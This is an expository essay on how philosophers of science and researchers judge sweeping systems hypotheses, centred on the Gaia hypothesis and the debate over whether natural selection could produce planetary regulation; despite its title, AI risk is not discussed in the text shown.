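# How scientists have judged sweeping hypotheses about whole systems: Gaia, nuclear winter and arguments about AI risk

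## The hypotheses, and what it means to judge a speculation

A grand systems hypothesis is a far-reaching claim about how a whole system behaves. It draws on several disciplines, and nobody can test it directly as a whole. The Gaia hypothesis, for example, holds that living things help keep the Earth fit for life. Judging it takes some knowledge of microbes, atmospheric chemistry, oceans, rocks and natural selection, and no single experiment covers all of them.

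Claims of this kind have fared very differently. An asteroid impact is now the textbook explanation for the extinction of all dinosaurs except birds. Most specialists reject a similar hypothesis, that a comet strike chilled the planet about 12,900 years ago. Both began as speculations, claims that went well beyond the evidence for them. Scientists had to decide how much time and money to spend on each, and how far to believe it, before they knew whether the evidence would support it.

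| Hypothesis | Who proposed it, and when | The claim | Standing in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaia | James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis, early 1970s | Life helps to regulate the Earth and so keeps it habitable | Disputed as a claim about regulation; few dispute that life and its surroundings shape each other |
| Nuclear winter | Paul Crutzen and John Birks, 1982 (smoke from fires); Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and colleagues, 1983 (the climate effect) | Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill the continents | Researchers agree that enough high-altitude soot would cool the planet; they disagree about how much a war would put there |
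| Dinosaur-killing asteroid | Luis and Walter Alvarez, Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, 1980 | An impact 66 million years ago caused a mass extinction | Widely accepted, with some argument left over the part that volcanoes played |
| Snowball Earth | Joseph Kirschvink, 1992; Paul Hoffman and colleagues, 1998 | Ice covered all or nearly all of the planet more than 600 million years ago | Most geologists accept ice in the tropics; how much ocean stayed open is unsettled |
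| Younger Dryas impact | Richard Firestone and colleagues, 2007 | A comet struck or exploded about 12,900 years ago, setting off a cold spell and the loss of large animals | Most specialists reject it; a small group still defends it |
| The Limits to Growth | Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, 1972 | Unchecked growth in population and industry would overshoot the planet's limits and end in decline | Contested as a forecast; some researchers still update the model and compare it with data |

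Gaia is the hardest of the six to judge as a whole. Öz (2026), in *The Strange Hypothesis That Suggests Earth May Be Alive*, writes that the British chemist Lovelock and the American microbiologist Margulis proposed that organisms, air, oceans, soil and rock form one connected system. The hypothesis doesn't require this system to think or plan. *Life on the Edge* (2025), a paper on how to recognise signs of life on other planets, calls the concept "perpetually controversial" but treats the close coupling of life with its nonliving environment as more or less beyond dispute. A scientist can therefore reject "Gaia" and still accept much of what its supporters care about.

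### Why ordinary tests fit badly

A researcher who wants to know whether a fertiliser works spreads it on some plots, leaves others alone and compares the harvests. This test requires many similar plots and a treatment the researcher is free to apply. Researchers testing a grand systems hypothesis usually have neither many similar systems to compare nor the freedom to intervene in them.

Researchers can run the obvious test of Gaia only on a computer, because it would require removing the life from a second Earth and waiting a few billion years. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) is one such attempt. It concludes that habitable conditions may persist without life regulating anything, because substances such as water and carbon dioxide cycle between a planet's reservoirs. This challenges the strongest version of Gaia, but the result depends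 on the model's assumptions about planets. In *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences* (2019), the philosopher Adrian Currie distinguishes models from experiments. An experimenter studies a specimen and has to show that it is typical of its class. The makers of a model, such as a simulated Earth, have to show instead that they have simplified the right things, because a model represents its subject and is not a member of the same class.

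Some of the hypotheses concern events that may never have happened. Investigators of the deep past depend heavily on traces, the physical remains of an event, which scatter, fade and go missing. This is a bigger problem for broader claims, as Currie's own example shows. He is willing to say that we know humans caused the extinction of the moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand. People arrived on these isolated islands around the twelfth century and the birds were gone within a few centuries, recently enough for good evidence to survive. The "overkill" hypothesis extends the same explanation to mammoths, giant sloths and the other large animals that vanished from most of the world. Those extinctions are older and their dates less certain, the climate was changing at the same time, and in North America humans arrived along with other invaders, such as wolves. Evidence for the general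 claim would support the claim about the moa, but evidence about the moa supports the general claim only weakly, if at all. Currie thinks the general claim is probably false.

Nuclear winter has the opposite trouble: the event that would test it must never happen. A warning can also spoil its own test. If governments read *The Limits to Growth*, changed course and avoided a collapse, the absence of a collapse would tell nobody whether the original analysis was sound. (If they ignored it and no collapse came, that would be informative, but only after a wait of several decades.)

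Sweeping hypotheses also span several disciplines. A nuclear winter needs a war in which cities burn, fires that produce a lot of soot, plumes that carry the soot high enough to stay up, and an atmosphere that responds by cooling. A fire scientist can check the second step and a climate modeller the last, but hardly anyone is qualified to check all four. People can also easily overrate a hypothesis that depends on a chain of likely steps. If it needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the whole has only about a one in three chance (0.8 to the fifth power). Breadth can strengthen a hypothesis when several disciplines supply independent evidence for the same conclusion, rather than steps that must all hold. Currie calls such independent support "confluence", and credits the philosopher of archaeology Alison Wylie with emphasising it.

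### Feedback and homeostasis

Most of the six hypotheses depend at some point on feedback, an effect that acts back on its own cause. Negative feedback damps a change. For example, a person who gets too hot sweats, and the sweat cools the skin. Positive feedback amplifies a change. In an example from Öz, melting ice uncovers darker land and water, which absorb more sunlight and so cause more warming.

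The effect of a feedback loop depends on its strength. Suppose a disturbance warms a planet by 1 degree, and each degree of warming causes a further *f* degrees through feedback. The total warming is then 1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ and so on, which equals 1/(1 − *f*) degrees if *f* is between −1 and 1. If *f* is −0.5, the planet warms by about 0.67 degrees, so the feedback has absorbed a third of the disturbance. If *f* is 0.5, it warms by 2 degrees, at 0.9 by 10 degrees, and at 0.95 by 20. When positive feedback is strong, a small error in measuring it therefore produces a large error in the predicted warming, which is why people argue so much about its strength. If *f* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the change continues until some other process stops it. Snowball Earth relies on a runaway in the cold direction, in which ice reflects sunlight, the planet cools and more ice forms.

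(Real feedbacks change strength as the system changes, so nobody should read a forecast off this formula.)

Homeostasis means keeping conditions within a narrow range despite outside disturbance. The human body does this with temperature, and Gaia's supporters propose that the Earth does something broadly similar. Systems achieve homeostasis through negative feedback, but finding some negative feedback doesn't establish that a system is homeostatic. The feedback might be too weak to matter, or positive feedbacks might outweigh it. Öz points out that even a planet that regulates itself could do so in a way that suits life in general but is disastrous for many species.

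### Popper: what does the claim forbid?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper (1963), in *Science as Falsification*, traced his interest in the idea to Vienna in 1919, where his friends were enthusiastic about Marx's theory of history and the psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. His friends were impressed that these theories could explain everything, but Popper came to think this was their flaw. He once described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

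His more general example is of two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save a child. A Freudian can explain the murder by repression and the rescue by sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior and had something to prove. If a theory fits both acts equally well, neither act is evidence for it.

Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun in the sky should appear slightly out of place. Astronomers checked this during an eclipse in 1919. Popper was struck by how risky the prediction was. If the shift had definitely been absent, the theory would have been refuted, and most people before Einstein would have expected no shift.

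Popper drew several rules from this. A good theory rules out certain events, and the more it rules out, the better. A confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that could easily have failed. Investigators should agree beforehand on which observations would refute the theory. If its admirers rescue it after a failure by adding a convenient assumption or reinterpreting what it meant, the theory loses some of its scientific standing. Popper also allowed that some theories are more exposed to refutation than others.

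Popper thought an unfalsifiable idea could still have value, though people often remember him as calling such ideas worthless. He thought that nearly all scientific theories grew out of myths, that a myth could contain important anticipations of later science, and that people could develop one until it became testable. He expected some of Freud's and Adler's ideas to have a place one day in a testable psychology. But he held that until an idea became testable, no one could claim that evidence supported it.

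This standard separates the weaker and stronger claims within Gaia. The claim that life affects its environment rules out very little, while the claim that the Earth would have become uninhabitable without life rules out a good deal. The lifeless-Earth model challenges the second claim. The standard works well here, although the test is a simulation rather than an observation, a case that Popper's eclipse example doesn't cover.

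### Lakatos: do the repairs lead anywhere?

In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Imre Lakatos (1973) objected that scientists don't behave as Popper wanted, and that science would be worse if they did. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone knew it could not properly account for the moon's motion, but nobody sensible rejected the theory for that reason. Lakatos suggested that a Newtonian who was asked what observation would make him give up Newton's theory would be as much at a loss as a Marxist who was asked the same question about Marx.

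Lakatos judged research programmes, which last for years and contain many successive theories. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravity and looks for a mistaken assumption about atmospheric refraction, or for an undiscovered planet.

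All programmes get patched, so what matters is what the patches yield. In a progressive programme, the theory leads people to facts they had not suspected. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, theorists only try to explain facts that others have already found. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers had predicted that the working class would grow poorer. When living standards rose, they produced a theory of imperialism to explain why.

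Lakatos acknowledged that this standard takes time to apply. "One must treat budding programmes leniently", he said, because they may need decades to make progress. He did not think it dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, provided that the record of its failures stays public.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* describes two difficulties with Lakatos's account. Lakatos gave no way to measure degeneration and no point at which it becomes fatal, so a defender can always ask for more time. It is also unclear why predicting something new should count for so much more than explaining something known. This second difficulty matters a lot for hypotheses about the past, because much of the evidence has already been collected. Lakatos later eased it by loosening his definition of a novel fact. Under the looser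 definition, a known fact can count as novel if the theorists were not trying to explain it when they changed their theory.

### Laudan: work on it, or believe it?

Popper was chiefly asking whether a theory is scientific, and Lakatos whether a programme is healthy. The American philosopher Larry Laudan pointed out that scientists make two separate decisions about an idea, whether it is worth working on (pursuit) and whether to treat it as true (acceptance). *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) builds on this distinction and opens with an example from physics. Physicists have proposed many theories that go beyond the Standard Model, the best current theory of matter. None has good evidence behind it, but many physicists still think the work is worthwhile. They would be wrong to accept these theories, but that doesn't mean they are wrong to work on them.

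Laudan had a rule for each decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is now solving them fastest. Suppose an old tradition has solved 200 problems over a century and now solves about one a year, while a new one has solved six in two years. Under Laudan's rules, a scientist should keep accepting the old tradition but may well work on the new one.

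Problems are hard to count. The motion of the planets could be one problem or eight. People from different traditions will divide the field differently, and each tradition may come out ahead by its own count. Barbara von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rule for pursuit in particular, considering whether cognitive science, then fairly young, was worth pursuing. New ideas are also difficult to judge this way, because an idea published last month has solved nothing yet and has no rate of progress.

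Duerr and Fischer approach that stage with an idea from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, that research is a kind of investment because hypotheses are plentiful and testing them takes a lot of resources. In their view, competent judges should weigh what an idea might provide, such as explanatory power or coherence, against the resources needed to test it. Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity or broad scope is a reason to believe a theory, but both are much less controversial as reasons to investigate one. Two rival ideas can both be worth investigating even though they can't both be true, so a field can reasonably pursue a wider variety of ideas than it accepts.

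Neither decision settles what a government should do. Officials deciding how many warheads to keep can't wait for climate scientists to accept or reject nuclear winter, and a modest probability that it is right may be enough for them to act. Laudan's distinction at least lets people act on a hypothesis, or fund work on it, without claiming to believe it.

### Achinstein and Currie: what is a speculation, and what is it for?

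Peter Achinstein has written a book specifically about speculation, and Chris Haufe's review of *Speculation* (2019) sets out its working definition. A speculation contains assumptions for which there is no known evidence, and people introduce it to explain, predict or organise phenomena. The same claim about an asteroid can therefore be speculation in one decade and well-supported science in a later one, if scientists find evidence for it.

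Achinstein also allowed for speculations that people make without caring whether they are true. His example is the imaginary fluid that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used in 1855 to work out the mathematics of magnetic fields. Haufe finds this baffling. Maxwell said outright that the fluid was imaginary, so complaining that it lacked evidence is like asking for evidence that Hamlet was of noble birth. Haufe seems right that "speculation" is the wrong word here. But whenever scientists use a made-up planet to argue about the real one, readers still need to know which parts of the model its makers believe and which parts are only there to make the sums work.

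Currie instead judges a speculation by what it does for inquiry. He holds that the value of a hypothesis depends on "what routes to new knowledge it opens up", not on how likely it is to be true. So he can think the overkill hypothesis is probably false and still want people to pursue it, because he expects them to learn a great deal about ancient extinctions along the way.

He and the philosopher Kim Sterelny had distinguished productive speculation, which drives research forward, from idle speculation, which fits the available evidence but leads nobody to do anything. Derek Turner objected that Currie was ignoring the dark side, and Currie agreed and added egregious speculation, which actively harms inquiry. It can do so by reinforcing a prejudice that never had proper support. It can also misinform people, for instance when a museum shows a guess about dinosaur behaviour as if it were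 a finding. One hypothesis may do good and harm together. It can be fertile in the laboratory while newspapers present it as established truth, and Currie's remedy in such cases is to mark clearly where the evidence runs out. (He half concedes to another philosopher that purely idle speculation may hardly exist, as almost any idea is of some use to somebody.)

Max Dresow, in an essay on the palaeontology blog *Extinct*, identifies the main weakness of Currie's categories. Because they describe results, historians can use them to classify a speculation afterwards, but they give scientists little help in spotting a productive one beforehand. Dresow therefore proposes four constraints that anyone can check at the start. A speculation should not misrepresent or leave out relevant data, and it should not rely on unsupported prejudices. It should fit what neighbouring fields have firmly established,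 and it should not invent more entities than it needs. He thinks scientists can never safely relax the constraints on data and prejudice. They may sometimes relax those on fit and economy, at a risk, and he calls the result "dangerous" speculation.

Dresow's examples suggest when a speculation is worth the risk. The German palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher reinterpreted nearly all of the strange fossils from the Ediacaran period, before most familiar animal groups appeared, as variations on one body plan. This meant discarding most of the existing framework. Few colleagues accepted the whole idea, but many went back to the fossils with new questions because of it. Mark McMenamin proposed in 2011 that an enormous relative of the squid had arranged a bed of ichthyosaur bones in Nevada. Researchers could do nothing with that idea except search for the animal's remains, and Dresow knows of no scientific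 publication that discusses it apart from McMenamin's own. Dresow admits that reputation explains some of the difference, since Seilacher was a leading figure in the field.

### A vague idea that sets people working

The standards lead to different judgments most clearly when an idea is vague but stimulating. For example, someone might propose that life helps keep the Earth habitable, without saying which conditions it controls, how tightly, or by what means, and the proposal might lead chemists and biologists to take new measurements.

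A follower of Popper would tell the proposer to stop collecting examples that fit the idea and to say what would count against it. Until then the idea is what Popper called a myth, though perhaps a valuable one. If this advice is good, the history of such hypotheses should show that progress began when somebody turned a loose claim into one that observations could refute. Long periods of useful work on a claim that no observation could yet refute would be evidence against the advice.

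Lakatos would be more patient. He would let the work continue, keep a record of its failures, and check after ten or twenty years whether the changes made in response had led to any unexpected findings. If he is right, good and bad hypotheses should look much alike at first and become easier to tell apart later. His advice would look poor if scientists could have told them apart early, or if patience mostly prolonged work on unproductive ideas.

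On Laudan's view, the chemists can keep measuring as long as they keep solving problems, without yet believing the hypothesis. Vagueness need not stop them, because making an idea precise can be part of the work rather than a condition for starting it. Achinstein, in an earlier definition that Duerr and Fischer quote, counted "formulating H as precisely as possible" among the things people do when they pursue a hypothesis H. Laudan's standard would be harder to defend if evidence showed that people can't in practice separate the decision to pursue an idea from the decision to believe it, and that whoever spends years on an idea ends up believing it regardless.

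Achinstein's definition of speculation gives the least guidance. It would require the proposer to list the assumptions that lack evidence and say what the idea is meant to explain. That is useful discipline, and it is hard to do for a claim nobody has stated precisely. But the early Gaia hypothesis and the Nevada sea monster would both count as speculations, and the definition alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

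Currie would encourage the proposer more than the others would, because the new measurements are useful even if the idea turns out to be wrong. He would worry about the magazine article that announces a living planet. If his view is right, at least some rejected hypotheses should have left behind data or methods that scientists still use, and it should have been possible to predict which ones would. Dresow's constraints are the only criteria here that anyone could apply on the day the idea appears.

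## Arguments of principle: is Gaia one claim, and could evolution produce it?

The early Gaia hypothesis was vague in just this way, though it began with the definite observation that the Earth's air contains both oxygen and methane. The two gases react, so the methane would soon disappear if living things didn't keep replacing it. The Earth scientist Richard Boyle (2025) describes a thought experiment about this in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*. If some of the Earth's air were sealed in a container with some surface rock for 10,000 years, reactions between them would change both considerably, whereas Martian air and rock would stay much as they were. Lovelock thought that this kind of chemical imbalance would be the surest sign of life on another planet.

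In 1974 Lovelock and Margulis published a much bolder claim, that life had "acquired control of the planetary environment" soon after it began. Their paper was titled "Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere". "Biosphere" here means all living things, though Lovelock later admitted that he sometimes used the word for the whole surface of the Earth. In *Gaia*, Meynell and Lopez pick out three descriptions of Gaia from the paper: all living things acting as "a single entity" to regulate chemistry and perhaps climate, an "active adaptive control system", and a new entity whose properties nobody could predict from its parts. Lovelock and Margulis also thought it reasonable to ask what each gas in the air was for, just as a physiologist asks what a clotting protein does in the blood.

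The chemical imbalance does not show any of this. A bonfire keeps the air around it hot and smoky without regulating anything. Boyle reports the same objection from Toby Tyrrell, one of Gaia's harshest critics, who argues that an atmosphere far from equilibrium requires only that life affects its surroundings, which it could do without holding them steady.

### Five claims under one name

James Kirchner, an Earth scientist and another critic, found in *The Gaia hypothesis* (1989) that people were using the name Gaia for five different claims.

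| Version | What it claims | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influential | Life substantially affects the air, the oceans and the climate | Evidence that they would be much the same without life |
| Coevolutionary | Life and its surroundings shape each other over time | Evidence that the influence runs in only one direction |
| Homeostatic | Life's main effects on its surroundings are stabilising | Evidence that life's feedbacks, taken together, amplify disturbances to a named condition over a stated period |
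| Teleological | Life keeps conditions stable for its own sake | Nothing obvious, because a planet that life stabilises by accident could look just the same |
| Optimizing | Life makes conditions favourable, or even ideal, for itself | Evidence that other conditions would suit life better, once somebody has said which life |

The first two forms are easy to test and have passed. Plants and microbes change the air, and the air affects which organisms survive. Kirchner called these forms self-evident. He thought the resulting feedback loops were important, but they would not have surprised any geochemist.

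He found the strong versions "ill-defined, unparsimonious, and unfalsifiable" as hypotheses. When microbes first filled the air with oxygen, for example, they killed off the previously dominant bacteria wherever those were exposed to it, but animals later came to depend on it. Someone who says that life improves the Earth can count this change as a success from the animals' point of view, and could have counted the opposite change as a success from the bacteria's. Anyone who uses the word "stable" has similar freedom unless they say which condition is stable, within what limits and for how long. The idea of a purpose adds a further assumption without adding a prediction.

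In *The Gaia Hypothesis*, a second article he published in 2003, Kirchner also attacked the main appeal of the optimizing version, which is that the Earth seems to suit its inhabitants so well. Rainforest plants thrive in damp conditions that they partly create. But removing one tree barely changes the forest, while each tree's survival depends entirely on the conditions where it stands. Many kinds of seeds land in the forest, and the ones that can cope with the damp grow. This process would match plants closely to the climate even if they had no effect on it.

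He also pointed out that the homeostatic and optimizing versions conflict. Suppose that a microbe grows best at 20°C and gives off a gas that warms the planet. Below 20°C, warming helps the microbes multiply and make more gas, so the feedback is positive. The feedback is negative only above 20°C, where further warming harms the microbes and reduces the supply of gas. These microbes therefore stabilise the temperature only where they are making things worse for themselves. Many real populations also stabilise in poor conditions, after growing until they run short of food or foul their surroundings.

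### What supporters said, year by year

Kirchner's 2003 article quotes Gaia's supporters over three decades. The claim changed a good deal:

- **1974:** Lovelock and Margulis propose homeostasis "by and for the biosphere".
- **1982:** Lovelock and Andrew Watson write that life keeps climate and chemistry "at an optimum".
- **1988:** Lovelock describes most of our environment as "always perfect and comfortable for life".
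- **1995:** Lovelock, revising his 1988 book, recalls the hypothesis of the 1970s, that organisms hold conditions constant, and says that "the Gaia hypothesis so stated is wrong". He now thinks that regulation emerges from living things and their surroundings together, and that conditions are constant only in the short term.
- **1998:** Timothy Lenton, Lovelock's leading successor, says that organisms contribute to feedbacks that have kept the Earth's surface stable and habitable.
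- **2002:** Lenton says that the Earth system "self-regulates in a habitable state". In the same year Axel Kleidon still describes Gaia as life regulating the Earth for its own benefit.

Lovelock deserves credit for saying outright that he had been wrong, since Lakatos asked this of people who stay with a troubled programme. The new claim was easier to defend, partly because it was weaker. "Habitable" covers a huge range of conditions. Kirchner notes that one organism or another can live across more than 60 degrees of temperature and a hundredfold range of oxygen levels. Lovelock also wrote in 1995 that conditions change in step with the changing needs of life. It is hard to imagine an observation that would count against this, because the organisms alive at any time are the ones whose needs the conditions meet.

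Lenton, by contrast, restated Gaia as questions about whether life makes the Earth more resistant to disturbance, quicker to recover from it, or able to stay habitable under a wider range of conditions. Kirchner found this framing helpful, and his own objection had also changed. In 1989 he had called the strong forms of Gaia unfalsifiable, but in 2003 he argued that carbon measurements and ice-core records had refuted Lenton's version. Lenton and David Wilkinson, an ecologist, had already objected that Gaia concerns billions of years and that recent data might be unrepresentative. Kirchner replied that scientists know the recent past better than any other part of the Earth's history, and that there is no reason to expect a theory that fails there to do better against the poorer data of the distant past.

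### One planet and no offspring

Evolutionary biologists had a different objection, which was that they could not see how a self-regulating planet would come to exist. W. Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist, was a close friend of Margulis and had helped to confirm her theory that some parts of complex cells descend from bacteria. Doolittle (2022) recalls in *Darwinizing Gaia* that Lovelock's first book on Gaia "both delighted and infuriated" him. He reviewed it for the New York Review of Books, which turned the piece down. Margulis then helped him publish it in *CoEvolution Quarterly* in 1981, where she and Lovelock replied. Richard Dawkins made a similar case in *The Extended Phenotype* in 1982.

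Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Bodies regulate their temperature because ancestors who did it well left more offspring than rivals who did it badly.
2. This process needs a population whose members differ, differences that affect survival and reproduction, and offspring that inherit those differences.
3. The Earth has one biosphere, which has no rivals and has left no offspring.
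4. So natural selection cannot have given the biosphere a thermostat in the way it gave one to mammals.
5. Selection does act on the organisms inside the biosphere, but it favours whatever helps them to reproduce, even if it harms the planet.

Dawkins described what would have to be true for this conclusion to be wrong. The universe would have to be full of dead planets whose regulation had failed, with a few well-regulated ones among them. The successful planets would also have to spread copies of their life to new planets.

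Doolittle considered how natural selection would act on the organisms. Suppose a species limits its release of a harmful gas for the good of the planet. Releasing more might not harm the species for thousands or millions of years. Long before then, "irresponsible mutants" that gain some small advantage by releasing the gas will have replaced the others. In reply, Lovelock appealed to emergent behaviour in the climate, and Margulis to sources of variation that biologists had neglected. Boyle, who is sympathetic to Gaia, says that neither explained why helpful organisms would leave more descendants.

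Kirchner's version of the argument works even without the mutants. If 10 microbes in a population of 100 release a gas that improves the air for all of them, and every microbe leaves two descendants, there are then 20 such microbes in 200. The air has improved, but the trait's share is still 10%. If making the gas slightly reduces its makers' reproduction, so that they leave 1.9 descendants each, their share falls to about 9.5%.

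Selection can still favour costly help if the benefits stay local, the helpers live mostly among other helpers, and groups compete. Kirchner doubted that this could work on a global scale, because winds and currents mix the air and oceans around the whole planet. Organisms also sometimes benefit their surroundings by accident. Plants such as peas and beans house bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, and some of it leaks into the soil. But the plants keep what they can in root nodules, as one would expect if selection rewarded feeding the plant and not its neighbours.

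The argument is strong against the claim that planetary regulation is an adaptation, a feature that exists because of its benefit. It leaves open whether life stabilises the Earth as a by-product. Earthworms, for example, improve the soil for plants, but burrowing did not evolve for that reason.

### Selection by lasting longer

Supporters mostly argued that regulation is a by-product of life. In *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (2025), Lenton (an Earth scientist at the University of Exeter) insists that costly altruism "was never the hypothesis", but he accepts that describing homeostasis as purposeful had made it sound like an adaptation. On his account, regulation rests mainly on things like oxygen, which plants release as waste. Boyle points out that supporters must still explain why life's waste should make a planet more habitable than the products of ordinary chemistry would. They needed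 some process that would remove harmful arrangements and keep helpful ones.

In 2014, more than thirty years after his review, Doolittle himself proposed that selection could work through survival alone. In a population of 1,000 living planets, half might have a 90% chance of keeping their life through each hundred million years, and the other half a 50% chance. After a billion years, about 174 of the sturdier planets would still have life, and most likely none of the fragile ones would. No planet would have reproduced, but the sturdier ones would have gone from half the population to nearly all of it. Survivors also have longer to pick up further changes that help them last.

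This argument works well for 1,000 planets, but for a single planet it amounts to little more than the point that people could only find themselves somewhere life had lasted. As Lenton concedes, it does not explain why a biosphere would tend to become sturdier.

His own answer is sequential selection, in which one planet goes through many trials over time. *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (Lenton, Daines and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a machine that the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s from four wartime bomb-navigation devices. The machine had to keep four variables within set limits. Whenever they strayed outside the limits, it rewired itself at random until it found an arrangement that kept them within range. This process selected stable arrangements without any competition between them.

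On the Earth, each trial would begin when a new form of life changes its surroundings. If the change helps the organisms already there, they multiply until they push conditions past what suits them best, and the resulting negative feedback steadies the system, as with the warming microbes above. If the change is harmful and organisms respond too slowly, the planet may drift towards the limits of habitability. It might freeze almost completely, with life surviving near hot springs. When the survivors spread again, a new arrangement forms. Stable arrangements last until another innovation or an outside shock upsets them, so the planet spends most of its time in stable states.

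This mechanism needs neither rival planets nor altruistic microbes. It is also much weaker than natural selection. Lenton and colleagues say that it finds arrangements that are good enough and cannot refine them. In one simulation they describe, the system typically found stability again 10 to 30 times before everything died. Boyle asks why none of the Earth's resets was fatal. If life had a 90% chance of surviving each reset, it would have only a 12% chance of surviving 20 of them. (Perhaps the Earth was lucky, and nobody is around to ask the question on the planets that weren't.)

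In a 2025 article, Lenton argues that the odds might improve because life does not start from scratch after each reset; the survivors keep their genes and chemical abilities. He compares the biosphere to a gas molecule wandering through a row of connected boxes, each bigger than the last. The molecule will probably end up in the biggest box, which contains most of the possible positions. Large, diverse biospheres likewise allow more combinations of organisms than small ones, so a biosphere that keeps rearranging itself should tend to become large and diverse, and to stay that way. The weak point is the assumption that more diversity makes a system more stable, which Boyle considers dubious.

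### Doolittle changes sides

Meanwhile Doolittle had been looking for a population inside the biosphere. His slogan for the proposal is "it's the song, not the singer". Nitrogen, for instance, passes through a cycle of chemical steps, and many different microbes can perform each step. The microbes come and go while the cycle continues, much as a song outlives any one singer. As long as the cycle runs, it supports whatever organisms can perform one of its steps. A cycle could have several versions, and some might last longer than others.

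Simulations by Boyle et al. (2025) show how such versions might compete through their effects on the climate. One version could irreversibly change the planet in a way that ruins its rival, as happened to some low-oxygen cycles after oxygen built up in the air. Boyle admits that the winner makes the world suitable for itself, but not necessarily for life in general. It is also hard to say where one cycle ends and another begins.

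Doolittle brought these ideas together in a 2024 book, also called *Darwinizing Gaia*. He wanted to show that a Darwinian could legitimately argue for Gaia, "not that the hypothesis is necessarily true". He had mainly changed his view of natural selection. Doolittle (2025) summarises the book in an article, *Darwinizing Gaia*, where he still holds that Gaia fails the standard requirements. He would relax them so that lasting longer counts alongside leaving more offspring, and a thing's resemblance to its earlier self counts as inheritance. He adds that all life on Earth now descends from a single ancestor, which must once have had competitors, so the family of living things may have outlasted rival families.

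### Does a population of one evolve?

That article appeared in August 2025 in a Royal Society journal issue on the evolution of biospheres. The issue came out of a meeting that deliberately included critics. In its introduction, *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*, Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025) wrote that the participants had been working within "incompatible philosophies". Two of the issue's five editors, Lenton and the philosopher Samir Okasha, disagreed about whether Gaia's defenders had answered the old objection.

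Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, concede more to Gaia's defenders than Dawkins did. They accept that selection can work without reproduction or direct competition, and that a by-product can become an adaptation if selection at a higher level later preserves it. But they insist that selection needs a population. They borrow the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a school class in which every child is good at music. Each child may have had intensive training, or the school may admit only children who pass a music exam. Training would explain why these children are musical, while the exam would explain why the class contains these children instead of others. Natural selection provides the second kind of explanation. Sequential selection explains how one biosphere changed, so it resembles the training. The ancient rivals of the Earth's single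 surviving family don't help much either, because they died out before most of the features that Gaia is supposed to explain had appeared.

A formula called the Price equation makes the same point. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average = effect of selection among members + effect of changes within members

The selection part depends on how closely the trait correlates with success across the population. With only one member, there is nothing to compare, so this part is zero. *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia* (Bourrat, 2023) applied the equation to Gaia, and Lenton agrees that no selection term exists at the level of the whole planet. Lenton adds that selection among the planet's parts, such as ecosystems or nutrient cycles, can cause the changes within it.

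Hermida and Okasha also argue that if a biosphere acquires a feature that improves its chances and then survives, nobody can tell whether it survived because of the feature or would have survived anyway. They compare this to tossing a slightly biased coin once and getting heads, which doesn't show whether the bias made the difference. They conclude that the traditional criticism was "basically correct", although they allow that sequential selection might be good science under another name.

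In March 2026 two supporters of Gaia questioned whether the name was worth arguing about. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) argue that Gaia must be consistent with evolution, as it must be with gravity, but need not be derived from it. Meteorologists don't use quantum mechanics to predict the weather, and biologists would not accept having to derive the peacock's tail from particle physics. They complain that Doolittle says little about the environment in his book and ignores decades of simulations, including successors to Daisyworld, Lovelock and Watson's model of a planet of black and white daisies. They also think biologists never engaged much with the subject; Dawkins's famous critique took up three pages.

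Arthur and Wilkinson seem right about the logic. But if natural selection had built a planetary thermostat, there would be a general reason to expect it to work, as there is with a kidney. Consistency with evolution alone gives no such reason, because a planet that life keeps pushing towards disaster is also consistent with evolution. Supporters therefore have to show, one feedback at a time or with a convincing general model, that the stabilising effects usually outweigh the destabilising ones.

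The biologists' objection was very useful, and even some of the people it was aimed at say so. Arthur and Wilkinson credit the early critics with forcing supporters to distinguish life adapting to its environment from life changing the environment to suit itself. Phrases like "for the biosphere" became hard to defend, and supporters who still believed in regulation had to look for a mechanism. Some of what they found, such as how microbes come to recycle nutrients, would be worth knowing even if Gaia were false. The detailed account of one mechanism, sequential selection, did not appear until 37 years after Doolittle's review.

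Arguments about mechanism cannot show whether the Earth is in fact regulated. Hermida and Okasha doubt that its stability needs a special explanation, since any planet that absorbs sunlight and gives off heat will tend to settle into a steady state. They think only the long survival of habitable conditions might need Gaia to explain it, and the lifeless-Earth model suggests that even this might not.

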